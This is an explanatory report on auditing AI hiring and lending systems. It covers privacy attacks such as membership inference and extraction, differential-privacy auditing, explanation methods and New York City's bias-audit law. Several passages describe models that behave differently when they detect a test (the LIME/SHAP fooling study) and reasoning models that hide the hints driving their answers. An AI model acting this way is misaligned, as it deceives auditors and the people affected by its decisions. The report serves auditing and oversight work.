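The auditor also checks how long the company keeps data and who can open it, for example by looking for applications kept past the company's own deletion date or accounts that former staff can still use. If a use of data is likely to put people at high risk, the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment. The auditor can check whether the vendor wrote one before training the model and acted on the findings. Regulators carry out similar reviews, as the UK's has done with recruitment tools.

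If a model retains personal data, the EDPB also expects the deployer, here the supermarket, to check that the developer did not process that data unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement.

Deleting an application from the vendor's database does not remove what the model learned from it, so the auditor still has to test the model.

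### How membership inference works

Membership inference tests whether someone can tell from a model's behaviour that a given person's record was in its training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. An employer might discover from a hiring model that one of its staff had applied for a job elsewhere. If all the training data came from cancer patients, membership would reveal that the person had been diagnosed with cancer.

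The test works because models tend to do better on examples they were trained on. The auditor takes some applications from the training data and similar ones from outside it, runs them through the model and measures its error on each. For a language model, the error is how badly it predicts the words of the text. The auditor guesses that applications with an error below some threshold were in the training data, then checks the guesses against the vendor's records.

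A simple threshold works poorly because some texts are easy for any model to predict. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy of comparing the audited model with a reference model. If both predict a text well, the text is probably just easy. If only the audited model does, it may have memorised the text.

The strongest attacks use many reference models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used 128 per attack, each trained on a random half of a pool of texts. About half of the models had therefore trained on any given text, which showed how training on a text changes a model's error on it.

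Suppose the scoring tool's error on Anna's application is 1.1. Reference models trained on her application have errors of around 1.0, and those trained without it have errors of around 1.6, so her application was probably in the tool's training data. Ben's application is so ordinary that every reference model has an error of around 0.6 on it. If the tool's error is also 0.6, the auditor can't tell whether his application was in the training data, even though his error is lower than Anna's.

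### Why auditors report results at a low false positive rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 applications from the training data and 1,000 others, and the attack flags 100 of the first group and 10 of the second. The TPR is then 10% and the FPR is 1%.

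The attack classifies only 54.5% of the applications correctly, barely better than tossing a coin. But 100 of the 110 people it flags were in the training data, so an attacker could be fairly confident about them. Average accuracy doesn't reflect this risk, so researchers usually report the TPR at a fixed FPR of 1% or less. Random guessing would give a TPR equal to the FPR.

Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high for an attacker who searches a large population. Suppose an attack with that rate detects 10% of the people whose data was used in training. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data, the attack would correctly flag about 10 people and wrongly flag about 99, so about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. An auditor should therefore report how many candidates a realistic attacker would have to sort through.

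### How well does it work on language models?

Researchers often summarise an attack's performance with the AUC, the probability that a random training text gets a higher membership score than a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Some early results looked impressive because the comparison was unfair. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as texts the model had not been trained on. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Das and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program to tell the two groups apart. The program had a TPR of 94.7% at an FPR of 5% without any access to the language model, far better than the best published attack on that benchmark. It had detected changes in what people write about, which has nothing to do with privacy.

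Wang and colleagues built a fairer test by examining models partway through training. The developers had shuffled the training data, so the texts a model had already processed resembled those it had yet to process. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5, the level expected from random guessing.

None of those six attacks used the compute-intensive method with many reference models. Hayes and colleagues used it, training more than 4,000 models in all, and clearly beat chance. But when they trained models for one pass over a typical amount of data, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size up to 1 billion parameters. It reached 0.797 for one model that they trained for ten passes over the same data.

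In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and up to 32 billion parameters. They matched the two groups of texts closely, and the best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other material. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42. An auditor who compares the vendor's 2023 training data with applications from 2026 could introduce a similar mismatch, and should first check whether a program without access to the model can tell the two sets apart.

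These results mostly concern the huge collections of text that developers use to build general-purpose models. The vendor in the example is more likely to have fine-tuned such a model, meaning it trained the model further on a smaller set of job applications. Attacks work better on fine-tuning data, so a vendor can't dismiss the risk by citing weak results on general training data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets, and a TPR of 19.8% at an FPR of 1% on one of them.

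### Testing for memorised text

A model may also reproduce text from its training data. Asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it do this, according to *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026). An auditor can test for this by giving the model the start of a training record and checking whether it reproduces the rest.

A model can complete a text correctly without having memorised it. Any model might finish "I look forward to hearing from", for example. Researchers therefore plant invented records, called canaries, in the training data and keep similar records out as a control group. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used a language model to write unusual but plausible canaries. They then gave the fine-tuned model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of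 words) of each canary and asked for the next ten. If a model completed 40 of 3,000 planted records and one of 3,000 controls, the difference would be strong evidence of memorisation.

Canaries contain no real person's data, so the auditor can read them freely and repeat them in the training data to see how that affects the risk. But the vendor has to plant them before training, so an auditor who arrives afterwards can't use this method.

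A model can pass one privacy test and fail another. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. But extracting any of the 713 was impractical, because even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So an attacker could learn that someone's application was in the data without being able to read it.

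### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a model reveals. Let M be the training method, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person's data. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each example's influence during training and adding random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

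The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends heavily on ε (epsilon). At a false positive rate of 1%, and ignoring δ, an ε of 1 limits any membership attack to a true positive rate of about 2.7%. An ε of 4 allows up to 55%, and an ε of 10 allows 100%. A vendor that advertises differential privacy without stating ε therefore gives very little information about how strong the protection is.

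### How an attack puts a lower bound on epsilon

Mistakes in the mathematics or the code can make the real ε higher than the vendor claims. An auditor can look for such mistakes with membership inference. Let S be the set of results that lead the attack to guess that Anna's application was in the training data. If it was, the probability of that guess is the TPR, and if it was not, the probability is the FPR. The definition then gives:

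TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, so ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) ÷ FPR]

If an attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, and δ is near zero, then ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3, so a vendor's claim that ε is 1 would be wrong.

The auditor also has to allow for sampling error, which *SnapAudit* (2025) does by using a low estimate of the TPR and a high estimate of the FPR. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with Anna's application and 1,000 without it, and the attack guesses "member" for 100 of the first group and 10 of the second. A reasonable low estimate of the TPR is 8.2%, and a reasonable high estimate of the FPR is 1.8%. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.5, which still contradicts the vendor's claim.

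A successful attack proves that the model leaks, provided the comparison was fair and the result is unlikely to be chance. As in red-teaming, a failed attack is only weak evidence that the model doesn't leak. If the audit finds only that ε is at least 0.3, the real value could be 0.5 or 8. Only a correct mathematical proof, correctly implemented in code, can show that ε is below some limit.

### Auditing with one training run

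Training a model thousands of times is too expensive for most audits, and even the usual methods needed hundreds of runs. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a method that needs only one. The auditor prepares many test examples, called canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and can skip any that are uncertain.

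Before looking at the model, the auditor has even odds of being right about a canary. If δ is zero, differential privacy lets the model improve those odds by a factor of at most e^ε. Each guess therefore has at most this probability of being correct:

e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1)

For an ε of 1, an auditor can expect to guess right at most 73% of the time. An auditor who got 90 of 100 guesses right could conclude with 95% confidence that ε was at least about 1.6.

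Steinke and colleagues ran a one-run audit on an image classifier mathematically guaranteed to have an ε of at most 4, and measured a lower bound of 1.8. The guarantee could still be tight despite this gap. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that one-run bounds are valid but do not seem to reach the true ε for some algorithms.

Later work has narrowed the gap. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used stronger attacks and raised the bounds up to threefold in some cases. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) tightens the bounds by using the full score for each canary instead of a yes-or-no guess. But strong guarantees remain hard to check. When *Detectability without Interference* (2026) audited image models with an ε of 1, every type of canary gave a lower bound close to zero, and results varied considerably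 between runs.

One-run audits still need the developer to let the auditor randomise the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for models that are already trained. The auditor needs some records known to be in the training data and some known to be outside it. Because the two groups may differ in other ways, the auditor estimates how easily someone could tell them apart without the model and corrects the result accordingly. The method gave useful bounds on privacy leakage for a small image model and a small language model, but it loses power when the groups have little in common.

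### When does a model count as anonymous?

These tests have legal consequences in the EU because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a vendor's model counts as anonymous, the vendor is exempt from many GDPR duties for the model itself, but not for the applications it used to train the model.

The EDPB's Opinion requires regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. They should accept a claim of anonymity only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is "insignificant" for everyone in the training data. They must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get that data. A public model may therefore need tougher tests than one that only a few employees can use.

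The Opinion lists membership inference and reconstruction among the attacks that developers could test. Under the Opinion, passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. The Opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so an auditor who measures a true positive rate of 3% at a false positive rate of 1% cannot tell from the Opinion alone whether the model passes.

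In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), France's data protection authority, CNIL, lists warning signs of memorisation, including rare or duplicated records, a large model with little training data, and fine-tuning on personal data. In most cases, CNIL expects the developer to run attack tests and document the results.

CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports, after replacing the patients' identifying details. Simple queries to the model extract personal data that came from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as exposed, or it can test stronger attacks to find out. The GDPR applies either way, but the hospital would need stronger safeguards if outsiders could extract medical data. CNIL also recommends that developers repeat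 the analysis regularly, because new attacks may work on a model that resisted the old ones.

### PANAME

Many companies lack the skills to run these tests. In June 2025, CNIL announced PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) with France's cybersecurity agency, a government unit that studies digital platforms, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria. The announcement, CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), explains that the research is scattered, that much of the published code needs considerable work before companies can use it, and that there is no standard way to code the tests.

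CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI released the first version of PANAME, their free software, on 7 December 2026, after about thirty companies had volunteered to try it. According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, it covers five steps, from connecting to a model to producing a report. It can run membership inference and reconstruction attacks with black-box or white-box access to the model.

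The software does not remove the cost of the strongest tests. CNIL's call for volunteers, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), asked companies whether they could supply reference models for attacks that need them, and what would stop them if not. A small vendor that can't afford to train extra models may have to rely on weaker attacks, which are more likely to miss a leak.

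## How does an auditor assess explainability?

Auditors first have to decide who an explanation is for. A rejected borrower wants to know why they were turned down, while a regulator may want to know how the lender makes decisions in general.

Documentation of a lender's AI system is mostly for regulators and the lender's own managers. The auditor checks whether it accurately describes the system's purpose, inputs and known limits. Notices tell customers that the lender uses AI, and the auditor can check that they go out when the law requires them. Explanations of individual decisions are also for the people affected. The auditor might take 50 refusal letters and check whether each gives the real reasons in words the recipient would understand.

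Technical methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output. They mainly serve engineers and auditors, but lenders can also use them to choose which reasons to give in refusal letters, so a mistake in the method can put wrong reasons in thousands of letters.

### Dividing a score between its inputs

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 10 × missed payments

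Clara earns 40,000 and has missed three payments, so she scores −10. The average applicant earns 60,000, has missed one payment and scores 20.

| | Clara | Average applicant | Effect on Clara's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in thousands | 40 | 60 | 0.5 × (40 − 60) = −10 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | −10 × (3 − 1) = −20 |
| Score | −10 | 20 | −30 |

Clara's score is 30 points below average, 10 because of her income and 20 because of her missed payments. The 10 and the 20 are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in the 1950s to divide the gains from a joint effort fairly. To calculate the values, the auditor starts with the average applicant, replaces one value at a time with Clara's, and records how much the score changes at each step. The auditor does this in every possible order and averages the results, though the order makes no difference here.

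The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender deducts another 12 points from anyone who earns less than 50,000 and has missed more than two payments. Clara is now 42 points below average. If the auditor changes income first, income accounts for 10 points and missed payments for 32. If the auditor changes missed payments first, they account for 20 points and income for 22. The averages are 16 for income and 26 for missed payments, so each input gets half of the extra 12 points.

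For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have Clara's values and the rest have average values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Because 20 inputs can form more than a million sets, SHAP, a popular method for calculating these values, often estimates them.

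The result also depends on whom the lender compares Clara with. Suppose the pass mark is 10 and the lender compares her with applicants who only just passed. On average, they earned 70,000 and had missed 2.5 payments. Clara is 20 points below them, 15 because of income and 5 because of missed payments. Income is now the main reason for her refusal, although the model and her application have not changed. An auditor should check that the lender chose the comparison group in advance and used it for every applicant.

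Shapley values also don't show whether an input is a proxy for a protected trait. The Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as such proxies in lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An attribution could correctly show that rental history lowered an applicant's score by 15 points without revealing that this input mostly penalises one racial group.

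### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. Clara needs 20 more points to reach the pass mark of 10, and the original formula offers several ways to get them:

- an income of 80,000 with three missed payments
- an income of 40,000 with one missed payment
- an income of 60,000 with two missed payments

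An explanation can tell a rejected applicant which changes would have made her application pass, without requiring her to understand the model's formula. But she can't undo a missed payment, and few people can double their income. An auditor can run the altered application through the same version of the model to confirm that it would pass, then consider whether a real applicant could make the change.

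The lender also chooses which counterfactual to send. Suppose it rejects Clara's neighbour, who would have passed with either a higher income or an address in another district. The lender can truthfully tell him to earn more without mentioning the district. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that this freedom makes it easy to leave sensitive attributes out of explanations. Auditors should ask how the lender selects counterfactuals and also generate their own, including some that change protected traits, as Barach's audit of individual decisions does.

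### Does the explanation match what the model did?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its decision. Even a clear and plausible refusal letter to Clara would be unfaithful if it gave her missed payments as the reason when the model had not used them.

The basic test is to change an input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If, according to the explanation, Clara's score is 20 points lower because she missed three payments rather than one, changing the three to one should raise it by 20 points. Changing an input that supposedly had no effect should not change the score. An auditor can also test an explanation method on a model built so that the correct explanation is known.

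These tests can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. An auditor can learn little from a model's response to such a person about how it treats real applicants, and a dishonest company can exploit this by building a model that treats real and impossible applicants differently.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2019) showed that a model can hide discrimination from two explanation tools. LIME explains a decision by altering the input many times and fitting a simple formula to the model's outputs. SHAP also queries the model with altered inputs. The researchers built a model that discriminated by race when a record looked real but used a harmless rule when a record looked artificial. Race disappeared from the LIME explanation shown in the study and was largely hidden in SHAP's, although the model would still have discriminated against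 real people.

LIME and SHAP can also disagree when nobody is cheating, because they alter inputs and weight the model's outputs differently. A company that runs both can report whichever explanation looks better, so the auditor should ask which methods the company tried.

Newer research suggests auditors can catch some manipulation but can't rule it out. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues and scored the resulting explanations with a measure called AXE, which always rated the correct explanation above the misleading ones. But the attack was several years old, and someone who knew the auditor would use AXE might design a different one.

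When a company explains a complex model with a simpler imitation of it, the auditor can also measure how often the two agree for each group. If they agree on 96% of decisions about men but only 80% about women, the imitation may give a misleading picture of how the real model treats women. Some difference between groups is normal, since no imitation is perfect.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes two theoretical limits on auditing explanations. A 2022 proof showed that a company can make an unfair model look fair, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards and does not inspect the model. This is a good argument for giving auditors white-box access. Work from 2023 found that detecting such manipulation is NP-hard under certain assumptions, which means no known method can solve every case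 in a reasonable time, though auditors may still catch particular cases. An auditor without white-box access can at least compare the explanations with the lender's real decisions, where the lender has no reason to make the model switch to a harmless rule.

### When a language model explains itself

If a hiring or lending tool runs on a language model, the vendor can prompt the model for an explanation of its score. That explanation is also generated text, so it may sound convincing without describing what produced the score.

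Researchers often test a model's written reasoning by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version, in which researchers add a sentence to a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, many studies count the reasoning as unfaithful.

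Models that write out their reasoning before answering often fail this test. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. The gap was wider for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

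These figures come from keyword searches and are only approximate. The choice of grader also affects the results. *Lie to Me* reports that models acknowledged hints in 69.7% or 82.6% of cases overall, depending on which automatic grader checked the reasoning. For hints that tested whether a model would defer to the user's opinion, the graders differed by 43 percentage points.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to consider an answer that it then supports with reasoning it really uses. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect. This is a fair objection to treating all such reasoning as worthless, but it matters less to an applicant who lost ten points because of a recruiter's casual note and needs to know about it.

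An auditor could run this test on the supermarket's scoring tool by adding "The store manager likes this candidate" to 200 applications. If 60 scores rise by clearly more than they vary when the tool rescores an unchanged application, the auditor can count how many of those 60 explanations mention the manager. The auditor should check the text that recruiters or applicants receive, because the model's longer reasoning may contain information they never see.

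### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored or considered. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It could therefore write "missed payments" in Clara's letter without saying how many were too many. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but warns that more than four are unlikely to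 help.

The commentary also allows different ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who barely passed. In Clara's case, the first method ranks missed payments first and the second ranks income first. The letter could list both because there are only two factors, but with 200 factors, the choice of method could determine which four reasons an applicant sees.

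The CFPB's guidance on AI included *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on refusals based on complex algorithms, and a later circular on lenders' use of sample forms. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the regulation still requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, and has no exception for models that are hard to understand.

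In April 2026 the CFPB published a major revision of Regulation B. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three key changes. One effectively removes disparate impact as grounds for liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and none concerns statements of reasons. An auditor who finds a low impact ratio at a lender may therefore have less federal law to cite, but a false reason in a refusal letter is still a violation. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

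These rules cover credit, so someone the supermarket rejects for a job can't use them to demand reasons.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what this means. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain data about her equally. It also sent her a score suggesting her credit was very good.

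The court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It may be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, so Clara's lender might satisfy the court with a good counterfactual explanation. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

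Because the law requires a company to explain what it actually did, faithfulness is a legal matter as well as a technical one. An auditor can check faithfulness by comparing a sample of explanations with the scores and decisions in the company's records. In the Austrian case, this would have shown that a customer was refused for bad credit despite a very good reported score.

Companies also can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling their method a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A lender that buys its scores from a vendor should therefore make sure its contract lets it obtain this information.

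Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer relies on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly harms someone's interests. The GDPR's wording requires a fully automated decision, but Article 86 also covers decisions made by people who used a system's output, so it could help an applicant whom a recruiter rejected after looking at a score. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the right.

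It is unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86. Its published start date is 2 August 2026, but an amendment has delayed the rules for classifying most of the systems it covers, including hiring tools, until 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. A company could argue that nobody can invoke the right until those rules apply, so an auditor should report the start date as legally uncertain.

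### Do people need evidence more than explanations?

The woman in the Austrian case had reason to doubt the explanation she was given only because it contradicted the refusal. Most people would not notice that a plausible explanation was false. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people therefore need evidence they can use to challenge a decision, such as the data behind it, comparable cases or a chance to test the system.

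Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the disputes that had ended, people challenging the system succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had some access to evidence about it, and in one of the 11 where they had none. For those with access, the quality of the company's explanation made almost no difference. Challengers failed in all four cases where they had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence.

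As Stewart acknowledges, these figures can't show that access caused the success. Lawyers tend to avoid cases they can't prove. Government agencies and well-funded campaign groups brought 85 of the 109 cases with access, and they can choose strong ones. Stewart also searched published enforcement actions for cases and counted a regulator's formal finding against a company as a success, which would have raised the success rate. In borderline cases, Stewart, who coded every case alone, recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system. Claimants with strong cases were therefore more likely to be counted as having access.

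Regardless of these figures, Stewart argues, it is unfair to let people challenge a decision but deny them the means to show that it was wrong. Stewart proposes letting rejected people submit up to 50 altered versions of their application to a test copy of the same model. In one example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, and the employer then has to justify the difference. With an ordinary counterfactual explanation, the employer would have chosen what to change and could have left out the graduation year.

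The proposal has practical problems. A company could make its model behave differently during tests, as Slack and colleagues did. Stewart suggests unannounced inspections to catch this. Language models' scores also vary between runs, so the interface should rerun the original application several times for comparison. Many rejected applicants also won't have time to run tests.

Evidence is more useful alongside an explanation than in place of one, because someone who has no idea why they were refused has to guess which of perhaps hundreds of inputs to test. Explanations can also help people who accept the decision and want to do better next time.

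Some laws are moving towards giving people more evidence. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). This would help Clara if the lender had recorded three missed payments when she had missed only one, but not if the record was right and the model was unfair. An auditor can test whether the right to correct errors works in practice by sampling corrected records and checking whether the lender rescored the applications.

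## How has New York City's compulsory bias audit worked?

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. The law requires employers to publish the audit results but does not require the software to pass.

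### What the law requires

Employers and employment agencies may not use a covered tool to hire or promote people for jobs based in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

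Combining sex and race can reveal disparities that don't appear in the separate figures. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 black men, 40 black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do black and white applicants. But the impact ratio for black women is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67.

The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the notice as informing candidates of a right to opt out. However, *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, explains that they need not offer an alternative unless another law requires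 one, for instance to accommodate a disability. An applicant who objects to the tool may therefore have to apply elsewhere.

Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so the maximum could be much higher.

Because the law sets no pass mark, the supermarket could publish an impact ratio of 0.40 for women and keep using its scoring tool without breaching Local Law 144. It might still breach discrimination laws, which other agencies enforce. The law's supporters expected much of its effect to come from publicity, because applicants would avoid employers with unfair tools and employers would buy fairer ones to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

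### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this only if the employer uses its score or ranking in one of three ways:

- as the only factor in the decision
- as one of several factors, with more weight than any other
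- to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

The law would apply if the supermarket gave the tool's score a weight of 40%, a recruiter's reading of the CV 35% and the applicant's availability 25%. If the supermarket then swapped the first two weights, the law would no longer apply, although the tool would be the same and might reject mostly the same people. Few employers write down such weights, and outsiders cannot check them.

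For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law. Those who knew how the city drafted it said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. In public comments on the draft rules, civil society groups had often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. The city kept the test, as industry groups wanted.

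According to Groves and colleagues, the definition also excludes models whose weights a person has set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate. A points system that deducts ten points for every career break could therefore escape the audit, even though a trained model that learned the same deduction would need one.

### Few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles as a job seeker might.

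| | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also included employers already known to have published a report, which probably made publication look more common than it was. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants.

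A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use a covered tool, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the definition. It might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have kept its audit private, sent its notice by email or post, or put the documents where the students did not find them. Only some of these explanations describe a breach, and nobody outside the company can tell which one applies. The study calls this "null compliance". Researchers can therefore count the employers that publish but can't calculate what share of covered employers obey the law.

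Employers' answers suggest that the definition matters a great deal. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied an audit report, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the few published reports were below 0.8. This could mean that the tools were fair, but employers with poor results had a strong reason to keep them private, since a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fine. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some also said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. One employer had removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the tool.

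### What the published audits contain

A later, larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), collected every audit its team could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The team, which included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

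In this collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This contradicts *Null Compliance* less than it seems to, because the two studies count different things. An audit that reports 20 ratios, one of them below 0.8, counts towards the 53% even though only 5% of its ratios are low. The samples also differ, since Gerchick and colleagues covered another year of audits and included reports posted by vendors. All the low ratios they found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall, which supports the law's requirement to report combinations.

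Three quarters of the audit reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. The rules allow test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, but they do not specify what it should look like. One audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. If everyone's score comes from the same random range, about half of each group will score above the median, so the impact ratio will be close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats people. Another audit's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

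Audits based on real records can also be hard to interpret, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some results. An applicant to JetBlue might reasonably assume that its report covers only JetBlue's applicants, when it may include other employers' data.

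Eticas sells software for complying with the law. In its paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) point out that the law also does not specify where the data should come from or how old it can be. The racial breakdown in some published audits made them suspect that the applicants were not from New York. They recommend using only local data from the previous 12 months. This would make audits more relevant, though smaller employers would have even fewer applicants to analyse.

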